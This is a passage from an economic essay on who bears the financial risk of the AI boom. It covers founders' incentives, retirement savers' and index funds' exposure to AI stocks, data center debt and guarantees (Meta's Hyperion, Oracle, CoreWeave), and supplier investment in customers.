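Altman's risk-taking is hard to explain by pay. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second to its mission* (Dina, 2026) reports that he holds no direct shares in OpenAI and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator. Fore puts his salary at $76,000. A venture capitalist told Fortune (2024) that a founder like Altman would typically still own 7% or more of a company at OpenAI's stage. A 7% stake would be worth $35 billion at a valuation of $500 billion.

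Without those shares, Altman gains little directly if a bold plan succeeds and loses little if it fails, so his pay gives him no reason to prefer caution or boldness. Yet OpenAI has expanded aggressively. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) puts its spending at $665 billion.

Money may still affect Altman's decisions indirectly. Chang reports that OpenAI's plans for a listing will bring closer scrutiny of its dealings with related companies and of possible conflicts involving Altman's extensive personal investments. If OpenAI's growth helps companies he owns, he could profit from it without owning OpenAI. He also needs the support of investors and employees, who have financial reasons to want the company to grow. His case shows that a leader can be bold without a large stake, though stakes may still influence other people.

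In 2024, some investors were pushing hard for Altman to take a stake, a source told Fortune. The source said he resisted, arguing that investors should not put in money if they did not understand that the motivation was to reach helpful artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster. By October 2026, Dina reports, Altman had called his decision not to take stock a mistake and said that having no equity had damaged people's trust in him.

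A large stake would give Altman something to lose, but also more reason to care about the share price. Whether it made him more or less cautious would depend on its size relative to his other wealth and how soon he could sell it. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a possible listing, but Altman has ruled out going public that year.

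Altman told his interviewer that he no longer wants more possessions. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", adding that he wanted the most interesting and important job in the world and hoped to leave a mark. Such rewards can encourage risk just as shares can, because someone who wants to shape the history of a technology gains little from running a safe company that nobody remembers.

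### Catastrophe, reputation, mission and the wish to be first

Fear of catastrophe or blame makes founders more careful, while the wish to be first makes them bolder. A sense of mission can have either effect.

Founders would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it may seem. Suppose releasing a model early adds a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. That is close to the average American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year, and plenty of people would accept it in return for a vast fortune or a place in history. In a world of eight billion people, the same risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The founder bears one eight-billionth of that expected harm but receives a far larger share of the gains. A smaller disaster might not harm the founder at all.

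Reputation restrains founders most when harm is easy to trace to their company. A founder whose model helped terrorists build a weapon could expect lasting disgrace. Reputation restrains founders less when the damage is gradual or many labs contributed to it. It can also encourage risk, because investors, researchers and the press admire labs whose models are ahead. Broughman and Wansley note that venture investors' reluctance to criticize founders makes business failure less embarrassing, which they see as another way to make bold plans acceptable.

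A company's mission restrains risk-taking when the company gives up money for safety because of it. Altman says that OpenAI will put its mission before its share price and is ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. These are promises that public shareholders have not yet tested. His reported remark about reaching AGI faster shows how a mission can also be a reason to hurry. A founder who expects advanced AI to cure diseases will think that each year of delay means more deaths, and may accept a risk that looks reckless to others.

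Mowshowitz finds a similar tension at Anthropic. The company says it exists to develop AI responsibly, but he reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with the warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the company will not slow down on its own, even if its founders support a slower pace across the industry.

The wish to be first most clearly encourages risk-taking. A founder who cares only about winning considers finishing second as bad as failing completely. Suppose a cautious plan gives a lab a 30% chance of finishing first and otherwise leaves it a healthy second, while a bold plan gives it a 35% chance of finishing first and otherwise bankrupts it. This founder would choose the bold plan even with no shares in the lab and no interest in money. A founder who trusts no rival to handle the technology safely could make the same choice out of concern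 for the public.

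## What pension funds, endowments and small shareholders stand to lose

Venture funds and AI companies mostly invest other people's money. Much of it belongs to pension funds, endowments, governments and workers with retirement accounts, who can lose it without having any say in how a lab builds or releases its models.

An investor who knowingly took a risk for a fair expected return, and could have sold at any time, has no grievance just because the investment failed. An investor has a stronger grievance if someone else chose the investment, if the expected return was too low for the risk, or if there was no practical way out.

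### Limited partners and sovereign funds

Limited partners choose a venture fund's manager but not the companies it invests in. They usually face heavy penalties if they refuse to pay in money they have committed. Fund contracts often let a large majority of them remove the manager, and the biggest may sit on a committee that reviews conflicts of interest. But they have no shareholder vote in a lab the fund invests in. A limited partner that wants to leave early can try to sell its share of the fund to another investor, often at a discount and usually only with the manager's consent.

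A pension fund that backed a venture manager in 2019 chose to invest in startups in general. If one AI company now dominates the manager's fund, that is because of the manager's choices and the company's growth. Still, pension funds and endowments have lawyers and advisers and can invest elsewhere, so it is hard to argue that a loss on AI would wrong them. They have more reason to complain about their returns, since Phalippou found that the average venture fund with full cash-flow records did worse than the stock market.

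A large pension fund could easily lose more on AI through the stock market than through venture capital. An S&P 500 index fund holds about 500 large American companies roughly in proportion to their market value, and by one count, AI-related companies make up almost half of the index. Suppose a pension fund has $30 billion in such an index fund and $5 billion in venture funds, with half of the venture money in AI companies. If every AI holding lost half its value, the pension fund would lose about $7.3 billion on the index fund and $1.25 billion on the venture funds. Retired teachers with a promised pension would normally still receive it, but their employer would have to pay more into the plan. A university whose endowment lost money this way might have to cut scholarships or research.

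Sovereign funds, which invest a government's money, often buy shares in labs directly. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion. The funds chose the company and knew the price, but the citizens whose money they invest had much less say. By December 3, 2026, Anthropic was worth more than eight times that valuation, based on the market value in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), though the funds' gain per share was smaller because the company had issued more shares since the round.

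### Buyers of newly listed shares

A stock market listing can move risk from early investors to the public. An investor whose shares have risen tenfold can recover everything they put in by selling a tenth of the shares. After that, they can no longer lose money on the investment, but whoever bought those shares can lose everything they paid.

Anthropic's offering transferred little risk in this way. Almost 98% of the money went to the company, so the new shareholders mostly joined the old ones instead of replacing them. The larger transfer will come when venture funds and employees sell the rest of their shares.

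People who bought in the offering chose to buy after Anthropic had published a long list of risks, and they can sell on any trading day, though possibly for less than they paid. According to MarketWatch, the stock closed below its $83 offer price on November 25 and reached $121.04 on December 3. If it fell by half from there, someone who bought in the offering would lose about $22 a share, and someone who bought at $121.04 would lose about $61.

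Selling protects a shareholder only by passing the risk to a buyer. Somebody has to own every share, so being able to sell affects who bears a loss much more than it affects the size of the loss.

### How much of a retirement account depends on AI

Many American workers own shares in AI companies through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account in which the employee bears the gains and losses. Roughly two-thirds of 401(k) savers at the investment firm Fidelity keep their whole balance in a target-date fund (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*, 2026). These funds hold mostly stocks when a saver is young and shift toward bonds as retirement approaches. The median fund holds 93% stocks 45 years before retirement (Morningstar, *Target-Date Fund Landscape 2026*, 2026).

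Estimates of how much of this money depends on AI vary with the definition of an AI company. The "Magnificent Seven", a group of technology giants that includes Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, make up a third of the S&P 500, according to Marketplace's *Got a 401(k)?* (2026). Goldman Sachs used a wider definition in April 2026 and put the share at about 45%, up from roughly 25% in late 2022, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) gives the highest figure, 48.68% in October 2026, but his list of 41 companies includes eight utilities, which would still sell electricity if demand for AI collapsed.

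*How America Saves* (2026), which covers the 4.6 million retirement accounts that the fund manager Vanguard administers, reports that the average plan holds 76% of its assets in stocks. If all those stocks matched the S&P 500, Bianco's list would make up 37% of the plan. But plans also own foreign companies and smaller American ones, so the last two columns of the table assume that 70% of the stocks match the S&P 500 and ignore any AI companies among the rest.

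| Companies counted as AI | Share of savings if all stocks match the S&P 500 | Share of savings if 70% do | Savings lost in a 50% fall, if 70% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| Goldman Sachs's definition | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| Bianco's list | 37% | 26% | 13% |

On the wider definitions, AI-related companies make up about a quarter of a typical account, and a 50% fall in their shares would cost up to 13% of the account. In Vanguard's data, that is about $5,700 for the median account ($44,115) and about $21,800 for an account of average size ($167,970). Large accounts hold much of the money, which is why the average is so much higher than the median, and their owners would bear most of the loss in dollars.

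The estimate assumes that everything else in the account keeps its value, which is unlikely in a crash. The whole S&P 500 fell 49% after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, according to California Insider's *Economists Warn of Index Funds' Outsized Exposure to AI*. If all the stocks in the account fell that much, the median saver would lose about $16,400.

So far, savers have earned good returns from the boom for the risk they took. The average return in Vanguard's accounts was 19.3% in 2025 alone, more than enough to cover a 13% loss the next year. But someone who joined a plan near the top of the market would take the loss without the earlier gains to offset it.

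People close to retirement have the least time to recover. If a fund's share price falls from $100 to $50, a retiree who needs $20,000 to live on has to sell 400 shares instead of 200, and no longer owns the extra 200 when prices rise again. A 25-year-old with the same fund can leave it alone for decades and buy new shares while the price is low.

### Are savers captive?

ProMarket's *Your 401k Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (2026) gives the example of a municipal employee in Texas whose employer automatically enrolled her in a retirement plan in 2018 and who never changed her investments. A substantial part of her retirement now depends on Nvidia's data center revenue, though she did not choose this.

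Defaults have a strong effect on employees' choices. In Vanguard's data, 94% of eligible employees take part in plans that enroll them automatically, compared with 64% in plans that require them to sign up. Only 1% of participants who held a single target-date fund made a trade in 2025, although they were free to do so and the average plan offered almost 18 funds.

A 401(k) saver who wants to avoid AI companies can usually move to a safer fund, but may find none that holds other large companies without them. Plan menus are increasingly concentrated in large American companies and offer limited choice among bonds, according to CFA Institute's *How Asset Allocation Is Changing in Core 401(k) Menus* (2026). Leaving the plan can mean giving up the employer's contributions, which 96% of Vanguard's plans provide.

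The automatic choice may still be better than what many savers would pick. In 2005, 18% of the savers in Vanguard's data had more than a fifth of their account in their own employer's stock, so if the employer failed, they could lose their job and their savings at the same time. By 2025 only 2% did. Vanguard earns money from target-date funds, so it has a reason to present them favorably, but this change did make savers safer. Most savers could change their investments but don't pay attention to them, so the people who design the plans bear more responsibility than they would if savers were choosing actively.

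The complaint applies more strongly to index funds, which must buy whatever joins the index, regardless of price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to geese force-fed for foie gras. New companies used to wait months to enter the Nasdaq-100. After a rule change in 2026, they need to wait only 15 trading days, and Anthropic joins on December 21.

Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) cites one estimate that funds tracking all the major indexes could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic stock in the first month, and another that they could buy the equivalent of 29% of the shares sold in the offering. These purchases would support the price when some early investors may want to sell.

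The amounts are small for each saver. Funds and other products that track the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives the lower of two estimates of how much Anthropic stock they will buy, and Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion. At those levels, someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would own roughly $75 to $150 of Anthropic. Even if forced buying pushed the price 10% too high, the saver would overpay by less than $15. A typical saver's exposure comes far more from the established technology giants than from the faster entry of new ones.

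Private funds could give savers even less control over their exposure to AI. In *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble*, Palladino (2026) argues that public pension funds have moved workers' savings into opaque private funds, and that the Trump administration has now also opened the $15 trillion in private-sector workers' retirement accounts to these funds. She cites a report by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform that private equity firms are behind 25–30% of data center financing. She adds that people protesting data centers often don't know their retirement accounts help pay for them.

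The policy allows plans to invest in private funds, but they might choose not to. The Labor Department had also already accepted in 2020 that a diversified fund inside a 401(k) could hold some private equity. If plans eventually put 5% of their money into private funds, and those funds put 30% of theirs into data centers, 1.5% of a saver's account would be in data centers this way, far less than the quarter that is in listed AI companies. That would still amount to $225 billion for the industry. Savers would also find these investments harder to judge or leave, because private funds disclose less, rarely allow quick withdrawals, and often rely on their managers to estimate what their assets are worth.

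Private funds and new share issues finance AI more directly than an index fund does. When a saver's index fund buys existing Microsoft shares, the money goes to the seller. Microsoft benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money or pay employees in stock.

### Why diversified investors might restrain AI companies

An investor who owns shares across the whole market has a financial reason to care about the damage one company does to others. Investors and legal scholars developed this argument mainly about climate change, where an oil company's emissions can hurt farms, insurers and property companies in the same portfolio.

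Suppose a lab can release a model sooner by testing it less. This adds G to the lab's value on average, but causes an average loss of H to other companies, for example through cyberattacks. An investor who owns a fraction a of the lab and a fraction b of every other company gains

aG − bH.

A founder who owns shares only in the lab gains whenever an early release raises the lab's value, even if other companies lose more. A fund that tracks the whole market owns about the same fraction of every company, so it loses whenever the other companies' combined loss is greater than the lab's gain. If the release adds $50 billion to the lab's value and takes $80 billion from the other companies, someone who owns 1% of the lab alone gains $500 million, while someone who owns 1% of the whole market loses $300 million.

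Even unlikely disasters should matter to diversified investors. If other companies are worth $60 trillion, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing half of that is an expected loss of $30 billion, so these investors should oppose taking that risk to add $20 billion to a lab's value.

Financial ties between AI companies would spread some losses further. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 deals since 2023 in which investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a company that received the money got into trouble, its backers could lose revenue as well as the value of their investment.

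If diversified investors acted on this reasoning, they would weaken the third premise of the argument that AI companies take too much risk, because some of the people who bear the losses could use their votes to refuse the risk.

The same investors may also have reasons to resist restraint. A rule that slowed AI would lower G, and because AI makes up almost half of the S&P 500, savers would notice the fall in their accounts. ProMarket argues that this makes them a constituency against antitrust action. On November 5, 2026, two days after American voters backed limits on data centers in several states, the stock market lost $3.2 trillion. Palladino notes that the press blamed the election, but that anxiety about the AI boom was already growing. The formula favors restraint only where restraint prevents more damage to other companies than it costs the AI companies.

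### Votes, fund managers and losses that are not financial

Anthropic's public shareholders could not win an ordinary vote even if they all voted together, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic also has a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that generally carries no votes. The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with extra votes. Outside investors have more power at Amazon and Microsoft, where each share has one vote, but these companies only partly control what the labs they finance build.

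Shareholders' requests have been modest so far and have rarely succeeded. Shareholders voted down proposals at Apple in February 2025 and Amazon in May 2025 for reports on how the companies obtain or use data for AI. Neither proposal would have limited what the companies could build. Investors put much more pressure on companies in October 2026 by selling shares, but Palladino attributes the sell-off to heavy AI spending and growing debt at Google, Amazon and Meta. A company could respond to such pressure by spending less on safety.

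Fund managers usually vote on behalf of the savers who would benefit from restraint, and they gain little from using those votes well. If an index fund manager charges 0.05% a year and prevents a $1 billion loss to its savers by persuading a lab to be more careful, it collects about $500,000 a year in extra fees, and must pay for the research and meetings out of that. Rival funds that own the same shares get the same benefit without paying for any of the work. Managers also have a reason not to criticize these companies, because they want to run their retirement plans.

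Fund managers could share the cost by acting together, but they would risk an antitrust suit. In November 2024, Texas and several other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest fund managers, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. A joint effort to slow AI development could lead to a similar suit.

Even a perfectly informed index investor with full voting power would leave much of the harm out of its decisions, because H includes only losses to companies. Suppose the early release adds $50 billion to the lab's value, costs other companies $20 billion, and does $200 billion of damage to people's health and safety, none of which companies have to pay for. An index investor who owns 1% of the market still gains $300 million, although the release leaves society as a whole $170 billion worse off.

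Some harms to people can raise the value of a portfolio. If AI lets companies replace workers cheaply, profits may rise while wages fall. A saver with $44,000 in a retirement account could gain a few thousand dollars from higher share prices but lose a salary worth much more. A fund manager who votes the saver's shares only to increase the value of the account would support replacing the workers.

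## How cloud companies and their lenders divide the risk of data centers

Savers own much of the stock of the largest cloud companies, but lenders supply a growing part of the money for data centers. Lenders don't vote or share in the gains, so they care mostly about being repaid if AI does badly.

### From cash to debt

According to Furman's November 2026 figures, capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders rose from about half of the cash from their businesses in 2024 to 95% over the latest four quarters. The borrowed share of that spending rose from about 9% to about a third. For every $100 of cash from their businesses, the companies' borrowing therefore rose from about $4.50 to about $32. The cash would just cover the spending, but the companies borrow because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and keep reserves.

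Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of ordinary bonds in 2025, mostly with terms of more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). They have also promised rent to separate companies that borrow in their place. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's own balance sheet. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements pay for a rising share of AI infrastructure. A hyperscaler's reported debt can therefore be much smaller than the payments it has promised to make.

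### Who loses under each arrangement

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, its expected customers never come, and its owner can sell it for only $4 billion. Someone must bear the $6 billion loss. In the last three rows of the table, the company that owns the site raised $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion from lenders, and has repaid none of the debt.

| How the money was raised | Hyperscaler loses | Outside owners lose | Lenders lose |
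|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own cash | $6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hyperscaler's corporate bonds | $6 billion | Nothing | Nothing, unless the hyperscaler fails |
| Separate company, with a hyperscaler's guarantee that the site is worth $8 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | Nothing, unless the hyperscaler fails |
| Separate company, with no guarantee | Nothing | $2 billion | $4 billion |
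| Specialist cloud company | Nothing | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The hyperscaler's shareholders lose the same $6 billion whether it spends cash or issues bonds, because it must repay the bonds from its other income. Meta's bondholders, for example, can collect from its advertising revenue even if its data centers stand empty.

A separate company that owns a single data center usually has no income except the rent, so its lenders depend on the lease and on any guarantee from the hyperscaler tenant. The hyperscaler may also have to pay rent until the lease ends.

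Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave borrow to buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out. CoreWeave has many sites, so the failure of one may not bankrupt it, but all of them depend on demand for AI. The table shows the worst case, in which the company has no other means of repaying its lenders.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the joint venture that owns it, and Meta kept 20%. Meta (2025) estimated that the buildings and the power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion. The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

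Most of the money came from lenders. Beignet Investor, the company that raised it, issued $27.3 billion of debt, which the rating agency S&P gave a high grade of A+ (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*). The fund manager BlackRock alone bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, Fortune (2025) reported.

Meta will rent the whole campus. The leases start in 2029 and last four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total, according to its first-quarter report (Meta, 2026). Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Taken alone, these terms would expose the lenders to large losses, because Meta could leave in 2033 with most of the debt unpaid.

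Meta therefore also guarantees the value of the site for the first 16 years of operations. If it ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it pays

max(0, T − V),

where V is what the property is worth at that point and T is a threshold set in the contract. The thresholds add up to about $28 billion at first and fall over time. This is the mirror image of the call option in the earlier examples, because Meta gains nothing from the guarantee when V is high and pays more the lower it falls.

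Suppose that by 2033 the threshold has fallen to $25 billion. If other companies want the site and it is worth $24 billion, Meta can leave by paying $1 billion. If nobody else wants it and it is worth $10 billion, leaving costs $15 billion. Renewing the lease for another four years at the same rent would cost about $12.3 billion, so Meta might keep a site it hardly needs. The short lease therefore gives Meta much more freedom to leave when it alone has too much computing capacity than when the whole industry does.

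Meta also bears much of the construction risk. In *Study*, a blog post on the financing, findvalue23 explains that Meta must pay full rent even if the builders finish late, though it gets credits back gradually. Meta also covers any costs beyond 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the venture's owners would together bear the first $1.35 billion of an overrun and Meta would bear the rest.

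Meta thus takes most of the early losses. Blue Owl's funds lose if the site is worth less than they expected and the guarantee protects only the lenders' share. The bondholders lose if Meta cannot pay, if the conditions for the guarantee are not met, or if the threshold falls faster than the debt. In return for taking these risks and tying up their money, they earn 2¼ percentage points more than on US government bonds, according to Furman. On $27.3 billion, that is about $610 million a year.

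Little of this appears on Meta's balance sheet. At the end of March 2026, Meta valued its stake in the venture at $2.37 billion and put the most it could lose at $45.99 billion. That maximum is the sum of its stake, the first leases, the full guarantee and money it has yet to contribute, so Meta would lose all of it only if the site became worthless. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". It also leaves the venture's debt out of its accounts because it says it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture's results, such as finding new tenants and selling properties.

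Oracle's leases on a campus in Michigan have nearly the opposite terms. Its cloud unit has leased the whole campus, and the parent company guarantees the leases, according to Business Wire. The rating agency KBRA says the project can repay its $14 billion of notes without any lease renewal. Bondholders therefore do not face the risk of Oracle leaving after four years, but KBRA still rated the notes BBB, four grades below S&P's rating for Hyperion.

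The two agencies may judge such deals differently, but the main reason is probably that Oracle is a weaker company than Meta. Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on both deals, explains in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that no lease can lift a bond's rating above the level set by the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent. It puts both deals in the same category, where bondholders mostly take on the risk that the tenant fails. In a riskier category, the hyperscaler's support is missing or starts only when rent payments begin, so bondholders bear the risk that construction goes wrong or that the site ends up worth little.

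### What lenders charge for the risk

In a credit default swap, an investor pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if a company defaults on its bonds. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the fee reached a record 2.88% of the value of the bonds covered for Oracle, and more than 10% for CoreWeave. By late November, Furman put the fee at about 3% for Oracle, roughly four times the level a year earlier, and about 12% for CoreWeave.

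The fee gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. If sellers of protection only break even, the yearly chance of default is

p = s / L,

where s is the yearly fee and L is the share of the money that lenders lose in a default. If L is 60%, the fees imply a 20% chance of default each year for CoreWeave and 5% for Oracle. Over five years, that would mean about a 67% chance for CoreWeave and 23% for Oracle. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers want a reward for taking the risk as well as enough to cover their average losses.

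The return that buyers wanted on some of CoreWeave's bonds also rose, from the 9.6% interest rate at which the company issued them to about 15% by November. Borrowing another $10 billion at 15% would cost CoreWeave about $540 million a year more than at 9.6%. Owen (2026) writes in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* that nobody doubts the demand for CoreWeave's services, but that it is unclear whether its cash will arrive in time to pay its debts.

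These prices count against the argument's third premise, that the people who bear the remaining losses can neither price nor refuse them, because CoreWeave's lenders can do both. Lenders also appear to price small differences in how a hyperscaler backs a project. Clifford Chance compares two similar data center projects by the same developer, one where a hyperscaler rented the space directly and another where it guaranteed the rent of a tenant with no credit rating. Investors accepted about 0.2 percentage points less interest on the first, though differences in timing and construction could explain part of the gap.

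But the interest lenders charge for risk mainly restrains new borrowing. A company whose existing debt has a fixed interest rate can take more risk without paying those lenders more. Some of CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to 77 cents on the dollar by October, so investors who bought them at full price had lost almost a quarter of their money on paper. The interest rate they had accepted turned out to be too low for the risk.

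Lenders also put the least pressure on the companies that spend the most. Default insurance on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reached record prices in October too, but Reuters reports that it was still far cheaper than Oracle's. Lenders know these companies can repay them with income from advertising, shopping and other businesses even if the data centers fail, so they have little reason to ask whether each data center makes sense. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter was nearly double that of a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

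Shareholders were also more optimistic than lenders. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that share prices had run far ahead of debt-market prices. Neither group was necessarily mistaken. If AI companies' futures have become more uncertain, their shares can gain value while their debt loses it, as in the earlier example where a risky project transferred money from lenders to owners. Shareholders whose shares are rising have little reason to object to more spending.

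Lenders charge only for the losses they expect to bear themselves. If a lab's model causes $100 billion of damage to outsiders, its lenders lose money only if the lab has to pay for the damage and can't. The evidence from debt markets therefore weakens the third premise for financial losses but has almost no bearing on harm to the public.

### What happens to a data center if a lab cannot pay

Labs commit to buying computing years ahead because cloud companies want a guaranteed customer before they build. Published totals for Anthropic differ because they count different things:

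| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | $417 billion | Future leases of computing and infrastructure |
| Kahn, lower figure | At least $475 billion | Promises to cloud companies |
| Kahn, higher figure | Up to $750 billion | The same promises plus chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | Roughly $800 billion | All computing commitments, in his own rounded total |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives the first figure, and all four are based on Anthropic's registration statement. The $417 billion and the $475 billion probably overlap, since their sum exceeds even the highest total.

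Anthropic is not close to failing. It had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing, according to Mowshowitz, and the listing raised about $79 billion more. Together these would cover less than half of the $475 billion, so the rest has to come from customers or new investors. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that pace the company would take about seven years to bring in $475 billion, and at its pace in the first half of the year it would take twice as long. Some of that revenue also has to pay for staff and other costs.

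If a lab stopped paying, the cloud company would still have the building and the chips, which it could use itself or rent to someone else, though the chips would lose value as they aged. Suppose the lab had promised $10 billion a year. If it failed because a rival had better models, the rival might take over the capacity for $8 billion a year, and the cloud company would lose $2 billion a year. If demand for AI had collapsed, the best offer might be $3 billion a year, and the cloud company would lose $7 billion a year.

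The loss can spread beyond the cloud company if it has borrowed money or rents the site. Oracle is borrowing heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, as Furman notes. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its own lenders and landlords. The Business Times' *US$70 billion in 'phantom liabilities'* (2026) reported in August that Oracle's debt was one grade above junk, which many cautious investors won't buy. Oracle's lenders would lose money only after its shareholders had lost nearly everything, but they are much closer to that point than Meta's lenders are.

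Sometimes a third company promises to cover the shortfall. The Business Times describes how this works when a company borrows to buy chips for a customer:

1. A company created for the deal borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the customer.
2. If the customer stops paying, that company rents the chips to someone else or sells them.
3. If this doesn't bring in enough to repay the lenders, the guarantor pays the difference.

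The chipmaker Broadcom has given a guarantee of this kind for Anthropic. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's leases on data centers in Kentucky, according to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa, a consultant, argues that such guarantees can also secure rights to the computing power, which the guarantor might be able to use if the lab fails.

Companies in the industry had about $70 billion of guarantees off their balance sheets, according to The Business Times. Supporters say the possible cost of a guarantee falls as the debt shrinks over the years, and that the risk belongs with companies rich enough to absorb it. But lenders with a guarantee from Google do not have to judge whether Anthropic will succeed, so the interest rate no longer reflects that risk. That judgment falls to Google, which also sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it.

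Customers can also guarantee a cloud company's sales. Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity from one provider over five years, but it owes less if the provider can sell that capacity to others. The provider can therefore build data centers with much less worry about unsold capacity.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chipmakers and cloud companies also buy shares in their customers. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) examined investments among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. When one AI company invested in another, the two also traded with each other in 16.1% of deals, but those deals made up 46.4% of the total value. In most of these relationships, the investor was the supplier.

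The 46.4% figure overstates how much of the money came from trading partners. If ten investors fund a lab and only one sells it chips, Frost and colleagues count the full value of the deal.

A supplier has good reasons to invest in a customer. It can see how much computing the customer uses and how fast that use is growing, which an outside lender may not know, and its investment can help the customer secure scarce chips. But a risky investment can look cheap to the supplier. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses the $3 billion it spent making the chips, while an ordinary investor who put in $10 billion would lose all of it.

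This discount disappears when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the chipmaker has given up $10 billion to invest in the lab. The chipmaker is therefore most tempted to back weak customers when demand is slowing and it has unsold stock. These investments then also make its sales look healthier than they are.

Guarantees from suppliers have a similar weakness. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $500 billion financing partnership in which it may guarantee part of the future value of its customers' chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the support could cover up to 25% of a project and that Nvidia would decide case by case. According to The Business Times, such guarantees let a supplier sell more without adding debt to its balance sheet. But old chips lose the most value when companies have too many of them, which is also when Nvidia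 would sell fewer new ones, so it would have to pay on its guarantees just as its income fell.

### Are hyperscalers more careful than labs?

Hyperscalers have more to lose than young labs, and a loss falls on shareholders who also own a profitable business. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, puts Meta's AI commitments at $454.52 billion. That is close to Anthropic's $475 billion minimum, but Meta's third-quarter revenue was almost four times Anthropic's. At that pace, Meta could cover its commitments with less than two years of revenue, while Anthropic would need about seven, so Meta's risk of ruin is much smaller.

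Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and also shares in its losses. His control comes from Class B shares, which have extra votes but the same right to dividends and sale proceeds as ordinary shares. Class B shares make up about 13.5% of the company, so even if Zuckerberg owned all of them, they would give him that same share of both gains and losses, unlike a fund manager who receives 20% of the gains and 1% of the losses. Meta is planning a new class of stock with no votes to raise cash while protecting his control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Buyers of that stock would bear losses from decisions they could not influence, but the sale would not by itself give Zuckerberg a larger share of gains than of losses.

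Sharing in losses has not been enough to make the hyperscalers spend cautiously. The five biggest spenders put almost all the cash their businesses generate into capital projects. They may expect good returns, but they may also fear being left behind. In Carpenter's model, a manager with a large gain protects it by taking less risk. A hyperscaler can do this only if its existing profits would be safe without new investment. If AI could replace web search or change how people shop, investing less is also risky.

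Suppose a large cloud company is considering spending another $100 billion on data centers. If AI doesn't transform its market, the money is wasted. If AI does transform it and the company hasn't built the data centers, the company loses $1 trillion in value. It should build if it thinks the chance that AI transforms its market is more than 10%. At 15%, it would spend $100 billion to avoid an expected loss of $150 billion, even though it would most likely waste the money and bear the entire loss itself.

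The same spending may still be excessive when everyone's gains and losses are counted. Suppose that $700 billion of the lost trillion would go to a rival that did build, and only $300 billion would disappear. At odds of 15%, spending $100 billion on the data centers would then save everyone combined an average of $45 billion. Making the company bear more of its own losses would not change its decision, because it already bears all of them.

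## When investors' losses fall on taxpayers and electricity customers

When a cloud company loses its own money on AI, its shareholders bear the loss first. But government rescues, insurance rules and electricity bills could pass some of the losses from an AI bust to people who never invested in or lent to an AI company.

### What counts as a public backstop

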